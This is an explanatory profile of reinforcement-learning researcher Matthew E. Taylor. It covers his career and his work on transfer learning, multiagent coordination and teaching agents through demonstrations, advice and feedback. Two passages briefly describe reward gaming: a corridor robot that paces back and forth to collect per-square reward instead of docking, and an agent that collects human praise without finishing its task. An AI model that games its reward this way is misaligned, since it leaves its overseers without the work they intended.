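# Matthew E. Taylor: Career and Research from UT Austin to the University of Alberta and Amii

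## Taylor's posts from 2003 to 2026, and the field he works in

Matthew E. Taylor is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. He is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where he directs the Intelligent Robot Learning Lab (IRL Lab). According to *Matthew (Matt) E. Taylor*, published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), he is also a Fellow of Amii and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post with federal backing. His University of Alberta staff directory entry, *Matthew Taylor, PhD, AB*, dates his work on RL to 2003. He was still at Alberta in September 2026, when he spent five days as a guest of ScaDS.AI, a German AI centre (Valentin, 2026, *Welcoming Prof. Matthew E. Taylor as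 a Guest in Dresden*).

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

As an example, a cleaning robot moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. The robot is the agent, meaning that it observes its situation and chooses actions. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moving left and moving right. Moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is. The reward function is the rule that scores what it does. Here every move loses 1 point, and reaching the charger earns 10 points and ends the run.

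A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal description of an RL task. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the way actions change the state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. If the floor were slippery, the MDP would give a probability for each square where the robot might end up.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and "always go right" is the best one here. To compare actions, RL uses the Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Suppose the robot will always go right after its next move. On square 3, a move right has a Q-value of −1 + 10 = 9. On square 2, a move right has a Q-value of −1 + 9 = 8. A move left from square 2 loses a point and leaves the robot three moves from the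 charger, so its Q-value is −1 + (−3 + 10) = 6. The robot should therefore move right from square 2, because that action has the higher Q-value.

At the start, of course, the robot knows none of these numbers. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, begins with guesses (say, zero everywhere) and corrects one of them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* open to the robot in *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far each guess moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, if the first run begins on square 3 and the robot happens to go right, its guess for that move rises from 0 to 4.5. If the second run begins on square 2 and the robot goes right again, its guess for that move becomes 0.5 × (−1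 + 4.5) = 1.75. In this way, the charger's effect on the guesses spreads back along the corridor one square at a time.

A program can learn a task with four squares in a handful of runs. A robot with a camera has far too many states to list in a table, and falls and collisions may break it before it has learned its task. Much of Taylor's research aims to reduce this trial and error by reusing skills from earlier tasks or letting people teach.

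In an interview with Olagunju (2022), *Who is Professor Matthew Taylor?*, Taylor named the deep Q-network as his favourite algorithm. It replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network, and it learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Before that, Taylor explained, it was mostly up to the programmer to decide which parts of the picture mattered.

People still have to choose the reward function, and they can easily get it wrong. If the corridor robot gets a reward for every square it crosses, it will collect more by pacing up and down than by docking. Taylor and Kathryn Hume, then interim head of the Royal Bank of Canada's AI lab, warned managers about this in a *Harvard Business Review* article. Amii's *AI's Self-Teaching Abilities* (2021) summarizes their five steps for finding a use for RL, one of which is to be careful what you wish for.

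### Robot dogs, a failed project and a first faculty job

Taylor told Olagunju that as an undergraduate he had found physics research too hard and computing research too boring, and that his next job, in software, bored him too. *Matthew E. Taylor*, his page at Washington State University, lists a double major in computer science and physics from Amherst College in 2001, followed by two years as a developer. He applied to eleven graduate schools, and only the University of Texas at Austin admitted him. He was drawn, around 2003, by a professor whose robot dogs played soccer.

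His first project was pure programming in C, and after some months he had made almost no progress and was ready to drop out. "I just thought I was stupid," he said in the interview. He now describes the problem as a mismatch between what the project needed and what he could do. A second project, with less coding and "slightly more thinking", went well. He worked on transfer learning, in which an agent reuses in one task what it learned in another, and finished his doctorate under Peter Stone in the summer of 2008. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL and a professor at Alberta, sat on his doctoral committee. Taylor says he looked for an excuse to move to Edmonton from then on, and he moved there about nine years later.

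Taylor first spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California, in a group that studied teams of agents. He then spent two and a half years as an assistant professor at Lafayette College, a small undergraduate college in Pennsylvania. The Org's *Matthew Taylor*, a profile on a careers site, dates that job from July 2010 to December 2012, but it is a weak source for exact months.

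Taylor won his CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, while at Lafayette College, though biographies tend to mention it next to his job at Washington State. Lafayette College (2012) announced the award in August of that year. According to an abstract on the grants site Grantome, almost certainly for the same award, undergraduates were to play a crucial part in the research, which aimed to turn agents from tools for experts into teammates for people who cannot program. Taylor's later work on human teachers has the same aim.

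### Washington State and the vineyard drones

In January 2013 he moved to Washington State University in Pullman and started the IRL Lab there. He held the Allred Distinguished Professorship in Artificial Intelligence while an assistant professor, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Matthew E. Taylor*. CIFAR's *Matthew Taylor* lists an early career award from his department in 2015.

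When Olagunju asked about his most interesting project, Taylor described using drones to chase birds off expensive wine grapes. He said the usual method was to give guns to teenagers. Washington State University's *Protecting vineyards with drones* (2019) estimates that birds cost the state's farmers about $80 million a year in damaged crops. The team flew a small commercial drone over a vineyard outside Prosser, Washington, playing recorded distress calls and flashing light off reflective propellers. The sound worked better than the light. *Bird Deterrence in a Vineyard Using an Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, which Taylor co-wrote with Bhusal, Khanal and others, found that bird activity was more than four times as high on days without flights as on days with them.

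The effect was large, but the comparison covered only three days in one vineyard, and bird numbers can change from day to day for reasons unrelated to drones. Bhusal and colleagues asked for studies over several years and fields. The battery allowed two hours of flying a day, in 15-minute stretches. A person had to control the drone and keep it in sight, so the trial did not test whether a drone could learn to scare birds on its own.

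Taylor's group worked on detecting and pursuing birds automatically. He chaired the committee for Goel's master's thesis, *Engineering a Smart Scarecrow*, which used a pair of cameras to judge distances up to 7 metres with an error of 30 centimetres. That is a short range for a bird over a vineyard. In the interview, Taylor described a simple detection rule, which was to treat anything that moves above the horizon as a bird and fly towards it. Under that rule, a distant aeroplane would be mistaken for a bird. He conceded that the project "didn't get quite this far" with automatic pursuit. Former colleagues continued the work after he left, and WSU Insider's *Automated drones could scare birds off agricultural fields* (2022) describes a system designed to keep automated drones available around the clock.

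### The bank's laboratory

Taylor left for industry in the autumn of 2017, joining Borealis AI (now RBC Borealis), the research lab that the Royal Bank of Canada set up in 2016. He has said that he came to Edmonton to help start the lab there. Announcements at the time described him as joining an existing lab, and BetaKit's *RBC's Borealis AI institute snags Washington State University professor* reported that he would help lead and expand it. Both accounts can be true, since the lab was only about a year old.

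Sources give different titles for Taylor at Borealis AI. BetaKit called him a "senior researcher", as did Investment Executive, which added that he would lead the research and build up the team. Amii and The Org use "principal researcher", probably a later title for the same job. "Principal researcher" is a safer choice than "research director", which fits his duties but seems not to have been his title there. Borealis gave that title to Greg Mori, whom it appointed in April 2018 to run its new Vancouver lab, according to Simon Fraser University's *Borealis AI appoints computing science professor to lead BC expansion* (2018). Taylor became a research director in 2022, at a different company.

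He kept publishing, and in 2018 he gave an Early Career Spotlight talk at IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences, on how people without technical training can help an RL agent learn. That year the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made him a Senior Member. The period also produced patents for the Royal Bank. Trea's patent index *Matthew Edmund TAYLOR* lists three RL patents under his name that belong to the bank, issued in 2022 and 2023. Taylor remembered the place with some amusement, as suits on one side and nerds in T-shirts and shorts on the other. He thought the bankers understood that Amazon, Apple and the hedge funds could take their business if they didn't adapt.

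### Alberta, Amii and the chair

Taylor left Borealis in March 2020, according to The Org. That year he joined the Alberta faculty as an associate professor and received his Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and the chairs are part of the federal Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. They give researchers long-term funding for their own research and for training students (McGill University, *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). Amii (2025) announced the renewal of Taylor's chair that December.

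Amii is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. It funds researchers at universities and works with companies. In a hiring campaign that ended in May 2026, Amii put $30 million into the University of Alberta, which used it to appoint 25 researchers, according to the university's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026). Taylor had arrived three years before the campaign began.

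Two of his Alberta titles have changed since, but old biographies still circulate. His directory entry has "Full Professor" in the heading and "associate professor" in the text below. The heading is right. He was an associate professor in 2021 and 2022, and Amii called him "Professor" when it renewed his chair, so he was promoted between 2022 and the renewal. The same old text calls him a Fellow-in-Residence at Amii, a post he no longer appears to hold. Secondmind's *Seminar*, an earlier speaker's note, lists "Fellow" and "Fellow-in-Residence" as separate titles, while Amii's current profile and 2025 announcement use only "Fellow". Only The Org gives an end date for the residency, November 2023.

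In 2022 he took a second job as research director of AI Redefined, a Montreal company that makes software for people and AI agents to work and learn together. Its main product, Cogment, is an open-source platform for training these teams. The company put Taylor in charge of its research on multi-agent and human-in-the-loop RL, and in 2023 he and several co-authors presented a Cogment tool at a conference. The Org still lists the job as current, but Amii's profile does not mention it, so it is uncertain whether he holds it in late 2026.

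Also in 2022, he was a general co-chair of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), the main meeting of his subfield. His entry in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists him as one of four editors of the proceedings. He had won a best paper award at AAMAS the year before, in a track for speculative ideas, and had earlier sat on the board of the foundation behind the conference.

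### The IRL Lab since 2013

The IRL Lab moved with Taylor from Washington State to Alberta in 2020, but doctoral students in Pullman kept finishing their degrees under him during the Borealis years and afterwards, most recently in the summer of 2025. By then the lab's *Team* listed two postdoctoral fellows and thirteen graduate students, six of them pursuing doctorates and several with a second supervisor. Taylor describes himself as a hands-off manager who wants students to find out what they are good at. He asks for one undergraduate course in AI and a tolerance for not knowing what the right direction will be two days later.

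One student uses RL to place components on computer chips, another studies drones as first responders, and a third works on controls for assistive robot arms. A postdoctoral fellow applies machine learning to power grids. Taylor's publications since 2020 also cover warehouse layout, drug discovery and pilot training.

Amii's profile of Taylor credits him with a leading part in grants worth more than US$6 million from federal, state and industrial sources. That figure is best read as a minimum, because the profile is probably several years old. It mentions "over 100" papers, while dblp lists 50 journal articles and 142 conference papers up to 2025 (some of them two-page abstracts of longer work).

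## Carrying skills between tasks and coordinating several agents

An RL agent normally starts each new task from scratch, however much it has learned before. If the cleaning robot moves from its corridor of four squares to one of six, a standard algorithm sets every Q-value back to zero and trial and error starts again. Transfer learning aims to avoid this by reusing what the agent learned in an earlier task, called the source, in a new one, called the target. This can be difficult because the tasks may not match. A table of Q-values for four squares has no entries for squares 5 and 6, and a robot with a new arm has actions that its old Q-values do not cover.

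In his doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous Inter-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2008), Taylor asked how agents could carry knowledge between related tasks with different states or actions, and what information people would have to give them first. His main tool was the inter-task mapping, a table that matches the states and actions of the target task to those of the source task. He used it to build six transfer methods. Some transfer Q-values or policies, and others transfer recorded experience or rules.

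### Starting from old Q-values

The most direct method works as follows:

1. The agent learns Q-values in the source task in the usual way.
2. A person matches each state and action of the target task to its closest counterpart in the source task.
3. The agent gives each target state and action the Q-value of its counterpart: Q_target(s, a) = Q_source(map(s), map(a)).
4. The agent keeps learning in the target task and corrects these values as it goes.

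The mapping goes from target to source, so that even a new action gets a starting value. In the corridor of six squares, with the charger now on square 6, a sensible mapping matches squares by their distance from the charger. Squares 3 to 6 map to the old squares 1 to 4. Squares 1 and 2 have no true counterpart, so they also map to the old square 1. Moving right from the old square 1 had a Q-value of 7, so the robot starts with that value for moving right from squares 1, 2 and 3. The value is correct for square 3 but too high for squares 1 and 2, where the true values are 5 and 6. The robot still prefers moving right everywhere from the start, and a few runs will correct the values.

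### Keepaway

Taylor's main test was Keepaway, a practice game in simulated robot soccer in which a team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball while a team of takers tries to win it. An episode ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the field, and the keepers' reward is the time they keep it in play. In *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning* (2007), Taylor, Stone and Liu used three keepers against two takers as the source task and four against three as the target, both on a field 25 metres square.

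With three keepers, the one with the ball can hold it or pass to the closest or second-closest teammate. Its state consists of 13 variables, such as the distance to the nearest taker. The other players follow fixed rules. With four keepers, the state has 19 variables, and the keeper with the ball can also pass to the third-closest teammate. Play also changes because two takers chase the ball, leaving the third free to block passes.

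Holding the ball and the two old passes map to themselves. The new pass maps to "pass to the second-closest teammate", and the distance to the third-closest teammate maps to the distance to the second-closest.

Applying the simple formula is complicated here because two distances in the larger game correspond to one in the smaller game, so the program copies parts of Q-values. Distances on a field vary continuously, so it doesn't keep a table of states. In the main experiments, it computes each Q-value by adding up many small weights, each for one action and one narrow range of one variable. Suppose a keeper has learned a weight for passing to its second-closest teammate when that teammate is 12 metres away. In the larger game, two distances and two passes correspond to this combination, so the program copies the weight into four places. The keeper therefore starts with equal Q-values for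 passing to its second- and third-closest teammates in every situation, and has to learn the difference by playing. The program sets any weights that are still empty to the average of the rest.

Taylor and colleagues measured how long the keepers took to reach an average of 11.5 seconds per episode. They ran at least 25 trials for each setting. The hours below are simulated time, which passes about twice as fast as real time.

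| Practice episodes, 3 against 2 | Hours of practice | Hours to learn 4 against 3 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.75 | 16.95 | 19.70 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

If the keepers already know the smaller game, only the third column matters, and long practice cuts the learning time by more than two thirds. If they play the smaller game only as preparation, the last column is the fair measure. There, 250 episodes saved the most, 43%, and 6,000 episodes saved almost nothing. Nobody had a rule for predicting how much practice would work best.

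These savings depend partly on a slow baseline. The keepers tried a random action 1% of the time, a setting taken from earlier work. When Taylor and colleagues raised it to 5%, keepers without transfer needed only 17.57 hours, so the change helped about as much as transfer had. Transfer still helped at the new setting, but less. After 1,000 practice episodes, the keepers learned the larger game in 12.84 hours, or about 15.6 hours including practice. This was a saving of 11%, compared with 36% for the same amount of practice at the old setting.

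The method also worked with two other ways of representing Q-values. Neural networks learned slowest without transfer and gained a lot from it, while the fastest learners gained least.

Training first on a less similar task sometimes saved more time. For a game of five keepers against four takers, starting with 500 episodes of three against two cut the total time from 22.58 hours to 8.18. Starting with 500 episodes of four against three, which looks more similar, cut it only to 14.60, probably because keepers learn more per episode in the easier game. Training on Knight Joust, a simple board game in which a player crosses a grid while avoiding one opponent, also helped. A computer can play 50,000 episodes of it in about 20 seconds. Starting from its Q-values reduced the time for four against three to 18.90 hours on average, although results varied widely between trials.

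### When transfer hurts

Transfer can also slow learning, which researchers call negative transfer. To provoke it, Taylor and colleagues invented Giveaway, which has the same players and actions as Keepaway but rewards the keepers for losing the ball quickly. After 3,000 episodes of Giveaway, keepers took 32.94 hours to learn four-against-three Keepaway, compared with 30.84 without transfer. The researchers reported that the slowdown was statistically significant, but it is small next to the spread between trials (a standard deviation of about nine hours). After only 1,000 episodes of Giveaway, keepers learned slightly faster than without transfer. The experiment is weak evidence of harm, but it shows that most of the benefit of transfer disappears when the tasks' goals conflict.

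A poor mapping slowed the keepers less than one might expect. When the researchers mapped the new pass to "hold the ball" instead, keepers with 3,000 practice episodes needed 10.33 hours rather than 9.12.

In all these experiments, people wrote the mapping by hand, using what they knew about soccer. Writing a mapping is easy when the new action is just another pass, but it may be impossible when nobody understands how two tasks correspond. *Autonomous Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone, 2008) introduced MASTER, a method that learns the mapping from data.

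MASTER records what each action does in the source task. The agent then acts at random in the target task for a short time, and the program uses that experience to train a rough model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For every possible mapping between the two tasks, the program translates the source records into the terms of the target task and measures how well the model predicts them. A good mapping gives small errors. These checks use stored data, so they take computing time but no further trial and error.

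The test task was Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the standard version the car moves along a line, so its state is one position and one velocity. The target version has a three-dimensional valley, with two positions, two velocities and five actions instead of three. MASTER compared 240 mappings. The best one matched position to both positions and velocity to both velocities, with less than half the average error of any alternative. No single match for the actions was clearly best, so the program blended several, giving more weight to those with smaller errors.

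From the 2nd episode to the 473rd, agents that used the learned mapping did significantly better than agents without transfer. They did nearly as well as agents with a mapping written by hand. In a shorter version, the agent spent 25 episodes on the source task and 10 on random exploration, and it still did better than agents without transfer when the researchers included those 35 episodes in its training time. Averaging over all possible mappings made learning much slower than it was without transfer, which is a clearer case of negative transfer than Giveaway.

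MASTER has two serious limits. The number of possible mappings grows exponentially with the number of variables and actions, so testing them all is practical only for small tasks. The method also compares how the tasks behave but not their rewards. If someone moved the goal to the opposite corner of the valley, MASTER would find the same mapping and the agent would start by moving in the wrong direction.

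### How to measure transfer

By 2009 there were dozens of transfer methods, and researchers judged them in different ways. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, reviewed the field and set out five measures:

- **Jumpstart** is the improvement in the agent's performance at the very start of the target task.
- **Asymptotic performance** is the level it finally reaches.
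- **Total reward** is everything it earns during training.
- **Transfer ratio** is the gain in total reward divided by the total reward without transfer.
- **Time to threshold** is how long it takes to reach a chosen level.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Keepaway, 1,000 practice episodes produced hardly any jumpstart. The keepers began at 8.92 seconds per episode instead of 8.46, a difference that could be chance. Yet the time to threshold fell by almost half, so the old weights still helped the keepers learn the new game.

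Each measure also has a weakness. Time to threshold depends on which threshold the researcher picks. The transfer ratio depends on how the task counts rewards. If an agent with transfer earns 1,000 points and one without earns 500, the ratio is 1. A 500-point bonus for both would lower it to 0.5, though neither would have learned anything different. Taylor and Stone recommended using several measures together. They also distinguished the time an agent spends on the target task from its total time including the source task, and found that most researchers left out the source task.

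The survey compared methods by how much the tasks may differ, who chooses the source task, where the mapping between tasks comes from, what knowledge the agent carries over and which learning algorithms it can use. No method could reliably choose a source task, work out the mapping and transfer the knowledge without help, and none could predict when transfer would fail.

Taylor and Stone gave an example of why that is hard. An agent walks down a hallway to a junction with a room on either side. In the source task the reward is in one room, and in the target task it is in the other. The tasks are almost identical and their best policies differ only at the junction, but an agent that copies its old policy will turn the wrong way.

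They also doubted that transfer needed to be fully automatic, since a person would usually be involved somewhere. A program might instead propose several mappings and let the person choose. This was a concession for Taylor, whose dissertation had aimed for autonomous transfer. Some of his later work transferred knowledge from human demonstrations.

### Teams that must explore

At the University of Southern California, Taylor turned to teams of agents that have to find good actions together. *Matthew E. Taylor's Publications* lists a series of papers on this from 2009 to 2011, several with Manish Jain and Milind Tambe. One application was a mobile sensor network, a group of robots that pass data to each other by radio. The signal between two robots depends on both their positions, and small movements can change it sharply because radio waves bounce off walls and interfere with one another.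 The robots therefore have to try positions to find out how good they are.

Computer scientists call the standard version of this problem distributed constraint optimization. Each agent makes its own choice, neighbouring agents earn a reward that depends on their choices together, and the team tries to maximize the total. The agents are assumed to know the rewards in advance. Taylor and his colleagues dropped that assumption and gave the robots limited time, so every exploratory move risked the signal they already had.

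*When Should There Be a "Me" in "Team"?* (2010) reported that closer coordination could lower a team's reward, even before accounting for the communication and computing it requires. The paper named this unexpected effect the team uncertainty penalty.

An invented example shows one way it can happen. Four robots stand in a line, and the three links between them have signal strengths of 30, 30 and 80, totaling 140. An untried pair of positions gives a random strength between 0 and 100, averaging 50. To encourage exploration, the robots assume that any untried pair will give 100.

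If only one robot may move at a time, the second robot moves because its estimated gain is the largest. Its move changes the first two links, and the optimistic estimate is that both will rise from 30 to 100, a gain of 140. On average, each of those links will come out at 50, so the team's expected total is 50 + 50 + 80 = 180.

If neighbours can move in pairs, the second and third robots could gain 160 by changing all three links at once, so they choose the joint move. On average, it leaves the team with 50 + 50 + 50 = 150. Coordination makes them give up a strong link that the single robot would have kept.

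Coordination can also help, because joint moves can find good combinations that no robot could reach alone. It does harm when the agents overrate options they have not tried, because a larger group can take more risks at once. In this example, more realistic estimates would remove the problem.

### Deep learning, many agents and new bodies

Deep RL, which uses neural networks to handle large tasks, brought new interest in teams of agents. At Borealis AI, Taylor wrote *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with Pablo Hernandez-Leal and Bilal Kartal. A central difficulty is that several agents learn at once. When one agent changes its policy, the same action by another may lead to a different result, so from each agent's point of view the rules of the task keep changing, whereas an ordinary MDP assumes they stay fixed.

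The survey sorted the research into four groups. One covered what happens when ordinary deep RL agents share an environment, and the other three covered teaching agents to communicate, to cooperate and to model one another. The survey recommended that newcomers use the older literature on multiagent learning, and warned that heavy computing requirements and sensitivity to settings made results hard to reproduce.

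Taylor also continues to work on transfer, now with neural networks that can control many different bodies. In *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025), Przystupa, Tang and colleagues, including Taylor, trained a single network on 100 simulated robots with different arrangements of limbs. The network receives a separate description of each limb, including its mass and how its joints move, and outputs an action for each, so it can control a body with a new number of limbs without a hand-written mapping.

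The network usually needs further training to control a new body well, and retraining all of it may take more computing power than a robot has on board. To reduce the computation, the researchers either retrained only part of the network or left it unchanged and trained a small addition that adjusted its inputs. They tested these methods on six new bodies and three kinds of terrain. Performance improved even when they trained less than 1% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the original network contained.

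Retraining the whole network still worked best in most cases. For one body on uneven ground, the average reward was 1,260 before further training. It rose to 1,903 when the researchers added a few trainable inputs and to 2,254 when they retrained the whole network. A network trained from scratch on that body reached 1,679. The advantage over training from scratch was smaller on flat ground, and for one body training from scratch beat every form of transfer. Some additions made the robot perform worse at first, which matters on real hardware because a fall can break something.

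Przystupa and colleagues trained each network for five million steps on the new body, but the transferred networks had already trained for ten million steps on other bodies. In the 2009 survey's terms, the comparison counts only training on the target task. The earlier training is therefore easier to justify if one network will serve many robots.

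## How people can teach a learning agent

Transfer gives an agent a head start from an earlier task. A person who knows the new task can also give it one, even if they can't program. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Input*, Taylor (2018) listed three things such a person might provide: demonstrations of good behaviour, feedback while the agent acts, and a curriculum, meaning a series of practice tasks. His group has also worked with advice, comparisons and ratings. Researchers call all of this human-in-the-loop RL.

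### Demonstrations

Human-Agent Transfer (HAT) applies Taylor's earlier work on transfer to a human source. A program cannot copy a person's Q-values, and the two may not even see the same thing. In Keepaway, the agent receives 13 numbers while the person watches a picture of the field. Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, therefore transferred rules instead:

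1. A person plays the task while the program records each state and the action the person chose.
2. A standard rule learner condenses this record into a short list of if-then rules.
3. The agent learns by RL as usual, but the rules guide its early choices.

In the main experiment, a teacher controlled the keeper with the ball for 20 episodes, which took less than three minutes. The program summarized this play in four rules. Three gave the distances and angles for passing, and the last was to hold the ball in every other case. The rules predicted the teacher's choices with more than 87% accuracy.

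The researchers tried three ways of using the rules and ran ten trials of each. The table shows how long the keepers took to average 14 seconds per episode, and what they averaged after 30 simulated hours.

| How the agent used the rules | Hours to reach 14 seconds | Final average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Added 10 to the Q-value of the suggested action | 10.1 | 15.1 |
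| Had an extra action, "do what the rules suggest" | 8.57 | 16.0 |
| Followed the rules with a probability that shrank over time | 7.9 | 15.2 |

The teacher averaged only 10.4 seconds, and all the agents ended up doing better, including those that had no demonstrations. The demonstrations mainly saved time. Of the three final averages with rules, only 16.0 was significantly higher than the average without rules.

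Bad demonstrations also helped. When another teacher had to play at about five times normal speed, their average fell from 10.5 seconds to 4.3. Agents learned more slowly from this hurried play than from the teacher's normal play, but they still earned significantly more total reward than agents without demonstrations. These agents used the shrinking probability, which limits the damage bad rules can do. With the other two methods, some agents started well and then stopped improving.

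Only three people taught the agents. One had studied Keepaway for years and another was an expert in learning from demonstration, so the results are weak evidence of how well the general public could teach them. HAT also needs someone who can control the agent well enough to show it something useful.

### Advice on a budget

Advice takes less of a teacher's time, because the student plays and the teacher only occasionally suggests an action. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) gave the teacher a fixed number of suggestions and studied when it should use them. They limited the advice because they hoped agents would eventually teach people to play computer games, and human students have limited patience.

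Their measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions, according to the teacher's Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here are invented Q-values for two states in Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts:

| State | Up | Down | Left | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 510 | 505 | 500 | 10 |
| Ghost close on the left | 510 | 480 | 90 | 420 |

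In the first state a wrong move loses at most 10 points, so the teacher should save its advice for the second. Even there, advice gains nothing if the student was already going to move up, and only 30 points if it was going to move down. The measure is based on the worst possible mistake, which the student may not be about to make.

Torrey and Taylor compared four advising strategies. In early advising, the teacher uses up the suggestions at the start, while in importance advising, the teacher saves them for states whose importance is above a chosen threshold. In mistake correcting, the student announces each move, and the teacher gives advice only if the move is wrong and the state is important. Predictive advising works the same way, except that the teacher predicts the move from the student's earlier play.

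Pac-Man teachers could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one good game, while students trained for 1,000 games. When teacher and student were both of the more capable type, early advising made no significant difference. Importance advising helped, predictive advising helped more, and mistake correcting helped most. Weaker teachers, which averaged about 2,600 points a game, could still speed up learning for students capable of 3,800, but only if they used their advice to correct mistakes.

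Teachers predicted students' moves less accurately in Mountain Car, getting only about half right, and predictive advising no longer beat importance advising. The results also somewhat overstate how well advising would work in practice, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best. A teacher would normally have to choose one in advance.

All the teachers and students in these experiments were computer programs. The experiments show that the same amount of advice can help more at some moments than at others, which probably holds for human teachers too. They do not show that people can recognize those moments, since a person has no Q-values to subtract. They also do not show how much harm a person's bad advice would do. Mistake correcting is impractical with human students because, as *Learning to Teach* (2017) points out, nobody could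 expect a human player to announce each move beforehand. The paper proposes methods that work without this information.

### Praise and criticism

Judging a move is often easier than making or suggesting one. The simplest way to use a person's feedback is to treat it as reward, but the agent may then collect praise without finishing the task, as the corridor robot did when it drove back and forth instead of docking.

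In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, including Taylor, found another reason not to treat feedback as reward. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. For the first two runs, each participant saw one of three dogs. The "bad" dog walked through the green squares, the "alright" dog took a long detour around them, and the "good" dog took the shortest allowed route. On the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50.

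People praised the first step of the detour when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it otherwise. The step was the same in every case, but the feedback averaged 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

This resembles what RL researchers call an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's present policy:

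A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from state *s* if it keeps following its policy. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the shortest allowed route 10. The detour's advantage is 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, but 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest allowed route. A reward function would give the detour the same score in both cases. Trainers also praise less as a learner improves, and the advantage falls in a similar way. Once the dog always takes the shortest allowed route, the advantage of doing so is 10 − 10 = 0.

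The match is only rough. A dog that always takes the detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They may have judged it partly against the instructions, which asked for the fastest route.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). After each action it applies this rule:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

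Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate and *f* is the person's feedback. π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that choice more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the change larger for rare actions, to make up for the agent trying them less often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change can make it better.

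The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action about 30 times a second. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the program applied feedback to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to those before it. A trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of these, going to a cylinder, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded it there. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

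The experiment compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict a person's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It could also forget what it had learned. After the trainer had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still, a single further reward lowered the prediction for that action, and the robot drove forward. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

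The trainer was a co-author and knew which teaching strategies COACH could use, so the test is weak evidence that a beginner could do the same. The researchers had also designed the image processing by hand to pick out the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) dropped that step and extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

COACH can also fail if people give a different kind of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it may settle on a poor policy if the trainer scores each step like a reward or marks each action right or wrong. This happens because COACH ignores γ, the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. In their example, going left earns about 4 points at once and 10 more a step later, while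 going right earns 10 at once. With γ = 0.5, left is worth about 4 + 5 = 9, so right is better. COACH counts the later points in full, so it values left at about 14 and chooses it. Shah and colleagues added the discount and proved that the corrected version converges with all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent.

### Comparisons and ratings

In preference-based RL, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The program uses these choices to train a reward model, which estimates the reward for each state and action. The agent then learns from this model. The person does not have to watch the agent all the time.

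The standard model turns the estimated total rewards of the two clips, R₁ and R₂, into a probability that the person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is about 73%. Training widens the gap if the person picks the first clip and narrows or reverses it if they pick the second.

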